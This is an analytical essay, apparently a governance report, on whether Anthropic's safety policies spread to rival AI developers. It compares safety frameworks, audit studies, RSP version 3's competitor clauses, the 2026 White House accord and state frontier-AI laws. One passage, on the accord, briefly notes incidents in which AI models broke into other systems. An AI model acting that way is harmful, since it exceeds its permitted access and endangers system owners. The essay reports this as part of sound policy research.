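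Competition with Anthropic does not explain which companies kept their promise to publish a safety framework either. Mistral sells general-purpose models, as Anthropic does, but did not publish one. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, did, and so did G42, an Emirati company that hardly competes with Anthropic for staff.

### What the companies copied

GovAI writes that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's RSP. The extracts that METR collected for its December 2025 edition give this some support, but they also show borrowing from companies other than Anthropic.

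The policy that most clearly echoes Anthropic's wording is from Magic, a company that builds coding models. It introduces its four main dangers with the words "Our current understanding suggests at least", the same six words Anthropic had used to introduce its own list in 2023. Magic also used METR's term "autonomous replication and adaptation". Whoever wrote the policy had very probably read both Anthropic's list and METR's work.

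Microsoft's framework looks more like OpenAI's. Microsoft sorts risks into low, medium, high and critical, as OpenAI did in 2023. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both companies define medium risk as helping an existing expert produce a known threat, and high risk as helping an expert produce a new kind of threat. OpenAI's 2025 revision relies on only two thresholds, high and critical, so Microsoft's framework resembles the older version.

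Microsoft and OpenAI had a close partnership, which makes borrowing likely. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* quotes Microsoft on a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed models before release. The post criticizes Microsoft for sharing no details of the reviews. As far as the public record shows, the joint reviews did not come from Anthropic's RSP.

OpenAI was also ahead of Anthropic in tracking persuasion, the risk that a model could change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. Its 2023 framework included the category, which was not among the dangers in Anthropic's first RSP. By December 2025, Google DeepMind and Nvidia covered manipulation in their frameworks, but OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks. Fortune (2025) quoted Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, calling the change a mistake, while an unnamed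 safety researcher thought OpenAI could reasonably handle such misuse through its terms of service. Google DeepMind may have added the category because of OpenAI's early example or because European rules were starting to cover it.

The table applies these clues to the nine later frameworks. "Thresholds" means defined levels of dangerous capability.

| Developer | What suggests example | What suggests a common cause | Strength of the inference |
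|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | It competes with Anthropic and uses thresholds | It answered Britain in 2023 but published a framework only at the Seoul deadline | Strong that the pledge set the date, weak on content |
| Microsoft | Its risk levels closely match OpenAI's | It published at the deadline | Strong on the date, and fairly strong that OpenAI influenced the content |
| Amazon | Its "Critical Capability Thresholds" resemble Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" | It published at the deadline | Strong on the date, weak on content |
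| xAI | It uses thresholds, but relies more on numerical benchmarks than most | It published at the deadline | Strong on the date, weak on content |
| G42 | It uses thresholds | It published at the deadline and hardly competes with Anthropic | Strong that the pledge was the main cause |
| Magic | It shares wording with Anthropic and METR | It published after the Seoul summit | Fairly strong that Anthropic influenced the content |
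| Naver, Cohere and Nvidia | Little, since METR found no thresholds in their frameworks | They published after the Seoul summit | Fairly strong that the pledge was the main cause |

Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework, but it does not lead on everything. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic the highest overall score, 34 per cent, yet a company that combined the best practices of all twelve companies would have scored 54 per cent. Since 2026, Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor that has more effective safeguards at a comparable cost. GovAI welcomes this promise as support for a race to the top. The promise also allows for races in which Anthropic follows a competitor.

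### Safeguards against biological misuse

Safeguards against biological weapons are harder to explain for people who doubt that companies follow each other's example. These safeguards are working systems, not just documents, and companies put them in place without a summit deadline. Anthropic switched on its filters in May 2025 and reports that some other companies have introduced similar ones, but it gives no names or dates.

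A company that uses the filters has to run them alongside its models, and they block some harmless requests. Staff also have to deal with complaints, decide which customers should get exemptions, and make sure that partners who offer the model on other platforms use the same filters. Anthropic calls the cost reasonable but gives no figure. If Amodei's account is right, a safeguard this affordable will spread, but a company might also introduce it without following another company's example.

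No American or European law in force in May 2025 required a biological filter, so legal compulsion does not explain what companies did. They could, however, see more regulation coming.

The companies' earlier plans explain more. OpenAI's 2023 framework already allowed it to release a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower. High risk included meaningfully helping anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI had therefore committed to dealing with this danger 17 months before Anthropic switched on its safeguards.

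OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, a month before Anthropic acted. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that systems with high capability must have sufficient safeguards before release. METR reports that OpenAI had also found that some of its models, before safeguards were added, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

Google DeepMind also had plans in its May 2024 framework, which set a threshold for models that could significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats and listed filters and misuse detection among the possible responses. So neither company needed to see Anthropic activate its safeguards in 2025 to know that such safeguards were possible.

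Anthropic may have influenced those plans earlier, because its first RSP had promised automated detection and other strong measures against misuse for models this dangerous. But METR's proposal, published the following week, used biological weapons as its first example and called for monitoring and restrictions. As with the frameworks, either document could be the source of the plans.

Once several companies have safety frameworks, they are likely to switch on safeguards at about the same time, even without a summit or law. The common cause is that their models improve at about the same time, and each company acts when its own model reaches the threshold.

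Anthropic's example could still have had some influence, because test results were often ambiguous and Anthropic acted as a precaution. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has likewise treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. When a test result is unclear, the less careful choice looks worse if a rival has already made the more careful one. The same uncertainty could also have led each company to this approach independently.

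A better test would be a company that had made no such plans. Cohere's framework does not list biological weapons among the risks it covers, and Mistral had signed the Seoul pledge without publishing a framework. If either installed a biological filter soon after Anthropic did, Anthropic's example would be a better explanation than an earlier plan. The inference would be stronger if the company used a method that Anthropic had published.

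Parallel development explains most of the evidence for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though Anthropic may have influenced some details. But the case shows that a costly safeguard can spread among competitors before a law requires it. Defenders of voluntary action can cite that result even if Anthropic did not cause it.

### Records that would decide the question

Most of the public evidence concerns finished documents. Records that predate those documents would show what companies intended before Anthropic published its safety framework and what worried their managers afterwards.

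| Record | Finding that would support Anthropic's claim | Finding that would support parallel development |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's drafts from 2023 | Capability thresholds first appear after 19 September | Thresholds already appear in a draft from the summer |
| METR's correspondence with developers | Companies showed little interest until Anthropic published | Several companies had agreed to write a policy before then |
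| Google DeepMind's leadership papers from before May 2024 | Managers worry about losing recruits or customers to Anthropic | Managers discuss the British recommendations and the Seoul summit |
| Drafts of the Seoul commitments | Negotiators worked from the text of the RSP | Negotiators worked from government proposals |
| Board papers on biological safeguards | Directors cite Anthropic's decision as a reason for caution | Directors cite only their own test results and thresholds |

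Testimony from staff, especially those who moved between companies or took part in METR's discussions, could fill gaps in these papers. But staff have reason to remember a policy they championed as influential and a rival's policy as having no influence on them, so a dated draft should count for more than a recollection. METR's correspondence may be the most useful record because it could cover several companies and begins before Anthropic's policy existed.

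## Checking whether conduct changed and whether it lasted

A published safety framework is weak evidence that a company has become more careful. Writing one takes little effort, and the company may only be describing what it already does. The company can also word the important parts so loosely that almost any later decision would comply. Stronger evidence would show that the company did something it would not otherwise have done, and that it kept doing so after competition made it a commercial disadvantage.

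### Promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous behaviour, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated content and reporting publicly on what models can do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that the 16 companies had kept their commitments.

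Much of the wording was vague, so the researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions that kept the original language. On model weights, for instance, they asked whether a company had suitable cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect threats from insiders, and limits on which staff could access them. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the question described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis didn't count.

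The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must therefore have averaged only a little over 50 per cent.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so some scores could be too harsh. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to inform the public, and companies have good reason to keep quiet about how they guard their model weights. Some signatories also build few models of their own. But other scores could be too generous, because the study relied on what companies wrote about themselves.

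The scores also have no baseline, so a company that had tested its models carefully for years gets the same mark as one that began because of its promise. The six highest scorers all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and most of them are very large companies that might have published as much without the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report how they have acted on a commitment six months after making it, partly to show what they changed as a result.

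The government had asked all the companies for the same promises, so even a perfect score would not have shown that companies follow one another. The study is more useful for judging how well companies keep public pledges that nobody checks. It found that outsiders could confirm about half of what the companies had promised.

### Frameworks that are hard to break

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues graded twelve AI companies' safety frameworks, looking only at the documents. Their 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covered how each company identifies, measures and reduces risks and decides who is responsible. The median score was 18 per cent. Those industries have had decades to develop their methods, so low scores against such a demanding standard don't show that AI companies are careless.

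| | White House study | Framework study |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers graded | Public evidence of actions | Commitments in safety frameworks |
| Companies | 16 | 12 |
| Criteria | 30, each yes or no | 65, weighted |
| Highest score | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% |
| Lowest score | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% |
| Typical score | 53% (average) | 18% (median) |
| Main gap | Actions that companies kept private | Whether companies do what they wrote |

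The percentages in the two columns are not comparable because the criteria differ, so OpenAI's 83 per cent and Anthropic's 34 per cent do not show which company is safer.

Stelling and colleagues' most useful finding for judging conduct is that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. If a company has never stated a limit, nobody can show that it exceeded it. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, so in many cases there may also be nobody inside the company whose job is to check.

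Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks in later revisions without a clear justification. A company can have good reasons to change its policy, especially in a young field. But if it doesn't publish a list of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standard.

The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, tracks changes to AI companies' policies and compares the companies' actions with their written commitments. In 2025 it pointed out that xAI had missed its own deadline for replacing a draft framework with a final one. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were meant for models that could also act autonomously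 over long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

In the OpenAI dispute, the two sides disagreed about what the company had promised, which illustrates Stelling and colleagues' finding about loose wording. A record like the Midas Project's can show that a policy failed to bind a company on a particular occasion. It isn't enough to calculate a failure rate, because outsiders rarely see when a policy changed a decision, and they miss breaches that leave no public trace.

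### A lesson from the chemical industry

Responsible Care shows why a comparison group matters. American chemical manufacturers set up this voluntary programme in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow shared codes of environmental and safety practice but faced no explicit penalties if they didn't. In a study published in 2000, the management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members' toxic emissions with those of similar companies outside the programme and found that members were improving more slowly.

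A study of members alone could have missed this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that members cut their emissions by 20 per cent over several years while other companies cut theirs by 30 per cent. The programme could truthfully advertise the 20 per cent cut, although its members had fallen behind the other companies.

King and Lenox attributed the result to the lack of sanctions, which let companies benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it required. ISO 14001, an environmental standard that did improve American facilities' compliance with the law, requires certification by an outside auditor. Two programmes are too few to prove that auditing made the difference, but the contrast suggests looking for outside audits in AI pledges.

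A similar comparison would be difficult in AI because nearly all the leading developers have signed the same pledges. Researchers could compare the twelve companies that published frameworks with the Seoul signatories that didn't, to see whether the twelve test their models more thoroughly or delay releases more often. But the companies without frameworks mostly build less capable models and so have less reason to delay, which researchers would have to take into account.

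### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Conduct can improve and later slip back. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case, because the company published both the new policy and its reasons for abandoning parts of the old one.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Anthropic would not train or deploy a model without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable | A promise to delay only in certain competitive situations |
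| Current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft of model weights by states | Anthropic's own commitment for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | A written safety case once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | A higher threshold, and no promise of a written case |
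| Public account of the danger | Mainly reports on individual models | A Risk Report every three to six months, also covering some models used only inside the company |
| Future safety work | Less detailed plans | A published roadmap of goals, which Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments |

Anthropic also kept most of its internal governance. A named officer is still responsible for the policy, and staff can report breaches anonymously. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether the company has followed its own procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were safe.

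Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the main reason for the change. The old policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that if it paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. It says the world could end up less safe as a result.

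Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason. As GovAI explains, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold under the old policy could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive to decide that it had not. The political climate mattered too, since Anthropic no longer expected the government to help with the hardest safeguards anytime soon.

Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while careless rivals move ahead, "has not yet arisen". It therefore withdrew the promise before having to choose between keeping it and falling behind. This is evidence about how Anthropic expected competition to affect it, but does not settle whether Anthropic would have paused if required to.

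Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Some changes strengthened outside oversight, according to the change log in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Since April, for example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the panel with no financial stake in the company, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Another change reduced staff access to these reports. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance could read the complete text. Since July, Anthropic has promised the complete text to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to the rest, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some information.

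These revisions are small, and Anthropic explained each of them publicly, leaving the kind of record that Stelling and colleagues want from every company. The revisions also show how quickly a voluntary policy can change, so a claim that a company "has" a certain safeguard needs a date.

### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause lets a developer relax its safeguards, or makes them conditional, depending on what rivals do. Anthropic's policy has had one from the start, and GovAI traces how it broadened. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, was much broader. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If it did, it would have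 to press the US government to regulate the risk.

Anthropic previously started from a high standard and could lower it if its rivals were careless, but under Version 3 it starts from a lower standard and promises to raise it in three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
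| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To be at least as safe as they are, and to delay until it is | Anthropic needs strong evidence about all of them |
| One competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Anthropic does not promise to delay |

"Highly capable" here means roughly that a model could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in a field such as weapons development or AI.

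The promises to delay don't cover a close race in which at least one company is careless, because Anthropic would not be clearly ahead and its competitors would not all be safe. People worry most about a race to the bottom in this situation. Since April, Anthropic has partly addressed the gap by stating that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but this leaves the decision entirely to the company.

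Other developers have similar clauses. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had actually changed, and said it would announce the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind has written that its adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

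In the corporate sense of "race to the top", one company's conduct affects another's. Competitor clauses put that influence in writing, and it can raise or lower safeguards. Imagine four companies that watch one another closely and have safeguards at levels 5, 4, 3 and 2. If each promises to match the highest level, they all move to 5. If each may drop to the lowest level, they can all fall to 2.

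Whether linked policies strengthen or weaken safeguards partly depends on cost. Anthropic promises to match a better safeguard only at similar cost, while the clauses that let companies relax their safeguards matter most when a safeguard is costly. The same policies can therefore spread low-cost filters from company to company while letting every company avoid long delays.

Conditional promises can also leave everyone waiting. Suppose three companies each promise to adopt a strict safeguard once the other two have done so. They keep their promises whether all three adopt it or none does, so if they all start without the safeguard, no company has to adopt it first. The waiting could end if one company went first anyway, all three agreed on a date, or a government required the safeguard.

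Even a company that wanted to act would need to know what the others were doing. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its three situations applies, and its rivals have the same difficulty judging what Anthropic is doing. Independent evaluators with access to several companies could therefore both catch breaches and provide evidence that the conditions of a promise have been met.

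### Two readings of version 3

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's review in their own names, disliked version 3 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They describe three options for a company that can't provide the safeguards it promised. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise on paper and then use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and tell the public more about the danger. Williams and Freund think the last option is best, partly because they had never considered a pause likely.

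Much of Williams and Freund's case rests on Anthropic's Risk Reports. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because others are doing the same, it has to compare its safeguards with theirs, explain the benefits of continuing and list what it has done to seek regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve such a report. Williams and Freund write that no other frontier developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

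They also have reservations because Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. An outside review is compulsory only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information. A report that admits to unacceptable risk would also probably cause much less alarm than a leading company stopping work.

Critics of version 3 object that the promise to pause was central to the old policy. Some recall Anthropic employees telling them that the policy bound the company and that outsiders should hold it to account. Others point out that people made career decisions based on that promise. They argue that a commitment a company can cancel whenever it becomes inconvenient is only a statement of current intentions. In their view, the most prominent experiment in self-restraint by an AI company ended in February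 2026.

Defenders reply that the early policies contained escape clauses and were always meant to lead to regulation, which would bind everyone. GovAI's reviewers agree that the escape clauses were there, but say Anthropic let people believe that its promise was firmer than it was.

The two sides disagree about Anthropic's honesty and the value of a Risk Report, but less about the limits of acting alone. Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already found manageable and withdrew the promises that might have forced it to stop. We would expect this if competition lets companies keep precautions that burden them little but gradually pushes them to drop those that burden them heavily. It is also consistent with Karnofsky's argument that some of the old promises were badly designed and would have been worth changing even without rivals.

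Williams and Freund fear that other companies will use version 3 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. That would be a race to the bottom led by Anthropic, the company best known for the idea of a race to the top, and showing either kind of race requires the same quality of evidence. OpenAI introduced its competitor clause in April 2025, six months after Anthropic broadened its own, but this timing alone doesn't show that one caused the other. If a similar interval is too little evidence to credit Anthropic for OpenAI's first framework, it is also too little to blame Anthropic for the clause.

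### Pledges to slow down in the autumn of 2026

Between September and November 2026, AI companies made promises about outside scrutiny and the pace of development. These promises are a harder test than the early frameworks because a company that slows down can lose its position. The table separates what rivals did from what they only supported.

| Event | What rivals did | What rivals only endorsed | What a government brokered |
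|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September: Anthropic pledges to admit embedded evaluators | No matching pledge that Amodei mentions in his November progress report | Outside audits, when they signed the White House accord | The accord's provision for outside audits |
| September: OpenAI delays training its most powerful models | Anthropic delays training two months later, for different stated reasons | Slower development in general | Nothing |
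| 29 September: six companies sign the White House accord | The signatures alone show no change in conduct | Four layers of controls and audits | The whole agreement |
| 30 November: Anthropic announces a training delay and a 14-day wait | No new delay announced by OpenAI that day | Shared safety standards and limits on superintelligence, in OpenAI's essay | Nothing |

#### Embedded evaluators

In his September pledge, Amodei said the embedded evaluators would come from a group such as METR and have employee-like access. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

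This pledge addresses the weakness both 2025 studies found, that outsiders have to rely on what companies choose to publish. It also carries a risk for Anthropic, since evaluators with such access could embarrass the company. By November, according to Amodei, Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators. That is some evidence that Anthropic acted on the pledge, but a few weeks of work can't show that the arrangement will survive a serious disagreement.

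The evidence that rivals matched the pledge is much weaker. When Amodei reported on it in November, he named no other company that had made the same pledge, but wrote that the White House accord "advocated similar steps across the industry". The accord provides for outside evaluation, but an external auditor who assesses a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator with an employee's access. Amodei had not relied on example alone, since in September he had called on governments to make the other frontier companies match Anthropic.

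#### Statements in favour of slowing

Leaders of rival companies also spoke in favour of caution. Lotz describes months in which researchers and industry leaders called for slower development, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down.

A company can easily make such statements without slowing down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, gives an example from 29 September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". That day, OpenAI also launched a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Postponing a share sale may reduce pressure from shareholders, but it doesn't slow research.

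Anthropic's words and actions have also pulled apart at times, since its own development was speeding up while Amodei argued for a slower pace.

OpenAI took one costly step in September when it delayed training its most powerful models. But the security incident that prompted the delay is enough to explain it, so we can infer little from the delay about whether Anthropic's pledge had any influence.

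#### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence takes its name from the term that President Trump prefers for AI. It runs to a single page of text, plus a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It should also make sure that its models don't break into other systems.
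2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole system and receives reports from everyone involved.

Carrying this out would be a substantial change for several of the companies. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail, and the few other companies that mentioned a related role were not among the signatories. The change would be smaller for Anthropic, since it already had such an officer and a yearly outside review of its procedures.

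But the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and the text allows for the measures to be made law later. According to Basu, Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

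A government brokered the accord, so the signatures are weak evidence that the other five companies were following Anthropic. Recent events also gave all six companies a reason to sign. Mascellino connects the accord's passage about models breaking into other systems with incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed. Anthropic's pledge earlier that month may have made it easier to include outside evaluation in the accord, but we would need to see the drafts to confirm that.

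The accord also covers controls rather than speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. That doesn't make it less useful for catching faults. Responsible Care is a more worrying precedent because it too combined shared promises with no explicit penalties. Unlike Responsible Care, the accord provides for outside auditors, and how well it works will depend largely on who they are and whether they publish their findings.

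#### A training delay and a waiting period

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November involved action as well as words, since it included a training delay and a 14-day waiting period. Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted the delay. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

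The delay is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of version 3. None of the policy's three competitive situations seems to have required it, since the leading companies were close together and not all of them had shown that their models were safe. Anthropic appears to have slowed down by choice, nine months after it withdrew its general promise to do so. But if the delay was voluntary, Anthropic could also choose not to slow down next time, and a six-week delay is far easier to bear than an open-ended pause.

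On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay endorsing common rules, but an endorsement is not a change in conduct. OpenAI did delay training, but it did so two months before Anthropic. If the order of events were enough to show influence, we would have to conclude that Anthropic had followed OpenAI.

Anthropic would also wait much longer if other companies had to do the same. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) reports that the company wants a legal restriction of 60 to 90 days on AI self-improvement, compared with its voluntary wait of 14 days. Amodei also asked for a law that would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. This closely resembles the commitment that Anthropic dropped from its own policy in February.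 The company still seems to believe in the rule, but wants it to apply to everyone.

These promises will be easier to judge in 2027. Anthropic should not begin the main training of its next model before January, and its evaluators could confirm whether it waits 14 days after finishing a model that advances the frontier. Because Anthropic calls the waiting period experimental, the company could drop it without breaking a promise. For the other signatories of the accord, the first signs of changed conduct would be a named outside auditor, a board committee with the power to demand repairs, and a published finding that a company would have preferred to keep private. If a rival adopted its own waiting period without a new incident or a government request, that would be better evidence for a race to the top than anything that happened in the autumn.

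## Giving credit when company practice becomes law

Three American states now require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks, which Anthropic was the first to do voluntarily. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, New York's signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois's signed SB 315 in July 2026. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar requirement. Developers who sign it commit to detailed ways of complying with the EU's AI Act. Company practice may have influenced all four texts, but that is different from influencing rival companies.

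### What the laws took over and what they added

CSIS compared six state bills with the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal that Anthropic had written for legislators. All nine documents included four duties for developers: to write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version, assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce those risks. The leading companies' own policies already dealt with all four.

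SB 53 applies in full to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must have a framework that describes its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that apply when a model reaches them, how it protects model weights and how it ensures that staff carry all this out. But as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill sets no particular standard for any of these, so each company still decides what its framework contains.

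SB 53 mainly adds enforcement. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement addresses unexplained revisions, one of the faults Stelling and colleagues found, but a company can still lower its standard if it explains why.

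| Duty | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Independent checks | Developers disclose whether they use them | Developers disclose whether they use them | Compulsory yearly audit from 2028 | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
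| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the final text | Yes | Yes, mainly through a separate EU directive |

The EU code also covers more kinds of harm than the state laws, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

Illinois went beyond the other two states by requiring audits. It can also fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. But the auditor checks only whether a company has followed its own framework. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) warns that nobody can meaningfully audit a promise such as "we may also solicit external expert input". A company could also pass by following a specific but risky plan.

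### Four possible connections

When company practice comes before a law, the two may be connected in at least four ways. The practice may have given legislators a template. Companies may have adopted it because they expected a law. Their voluntary action may have delayed or weakened the law. Or companies that already met the standard may have backed the law to bind their rivals.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
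|---|---|---|
| Template | Bill drafts or sponsors' notes that borrow from company policies | The same duties in proposals older than those policies |
| Expected law | Companies act after a bill appears, especially those it would cover | Companies act with no law in prospect |
| Pre-emption | Lawmakers drop a duty because companies already do enough | Lawmakers act because voluntary measures have failed |
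| Binding rivals | Companies that already comply support the bill, while those that would have to change oppose it | The bill would cost its supporters as much as their rivals |

More than one explanation can be true of the same law. For example, a company might publish a framework because it expects regulation, and legislators might then copy the framework.

### Company practice as a template

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 presents company practice as a template for the law. Anthropic (2025) wrote that the bill's requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other developers, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already followed. Brookings similarly describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into requirements the state can enforce.

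The official account of the bill's origins gives the companies less credit. The California Assembly committee named three inspirations for SB 53: the EU's AI Act, an earlier California bill called SB 1047, and a report by experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom had appointed. None of these is a company policy, although ideas from company policies could have reached the bill through all three.

Anthropic's proposal for legislators came out while the main state bills were under discussion, so it could have influenced them. But CSIS found that the proposal was the only one of the nine documents without measures to protect models from theft or unauthorised access. Legislators must have taken those measures from somewhere else, perhaps from the companies' own frameworks. The evidence therefore suggests that the template came from the industry and several other sources, and that Anthropic deserves only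 part of the credit.

Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, wrote in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that AI companies know their best practices better than regulators do, so his bill let them write their own safety plans. He still wanted a law because, in his view, the companies had broken voluntary commitments and undercut one another on safety. If he was right, some of the Act's content comes from voluntary norms, but the Act exists partly because those norms failed.

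### Companies that expected a law

The dates only weakly support the idea that companies wrote frameworks because they expected state laws. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks five months later, at the deadline they had accepted in Seoul. If SB 1047 had been their main reason, the veto should have made writing the frameworks less urgent.

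Companies could still reasonably expect another bill after the veto. Newsom wrote in his veto message that "California will not abandon its responsibility", and he appointed the expert group to advise on a new approach. We would need the companies' internal papers to know how much that expectation mattered, since the Seoul deadline alone is enough to explain the date.

### How voluntary action can prevent a law

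Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled how an industry can use voluntary restraint to head off regulation. In simplified form, their argument has three steps:

1. An industry decides how much pollution to cut voluntarily.
2. Consumers look at the result and decide whether to campaign for a law, which would cost them time and money.
3. If they campaign, the political process produces a standard. If they don't, they get only the voluntary cuts.

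Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict law would be worth 100 to consumers and that campaigning for it would cost them 30. If the industry does nothing, consumers campaign and gain a net 70. If the industry voluntarily makes cuts worth 71, a law would add only 29, less than the campaign would cost. Consumers then don't campaign, and the industry avoids the most demanding part of the law.

Consumers end up with 71 instead of 70 in this example, so pre-emption doesn't harm them. But the industry can prevent a campaign with much smaller cuts when campaigning is harder. If a campaign cost 80, cuts worth 21 would be enough.

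Lyon makes the argument more plainly in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), an article for the magazine *Regulation*. He writes that the public is unlikely to lose from pre-emption because people who find the voluntary action inadequate can still campaign for a law. This depends on people knowing how much the voluntary action is worth. If voluntary cuts seem to be worth 71 but are worth only 30, nobody campaigns, and the public gets 30 when it could have had 70. The danger is greater in AI, where outsiders could confirm only about half of what companies had promised the White House.

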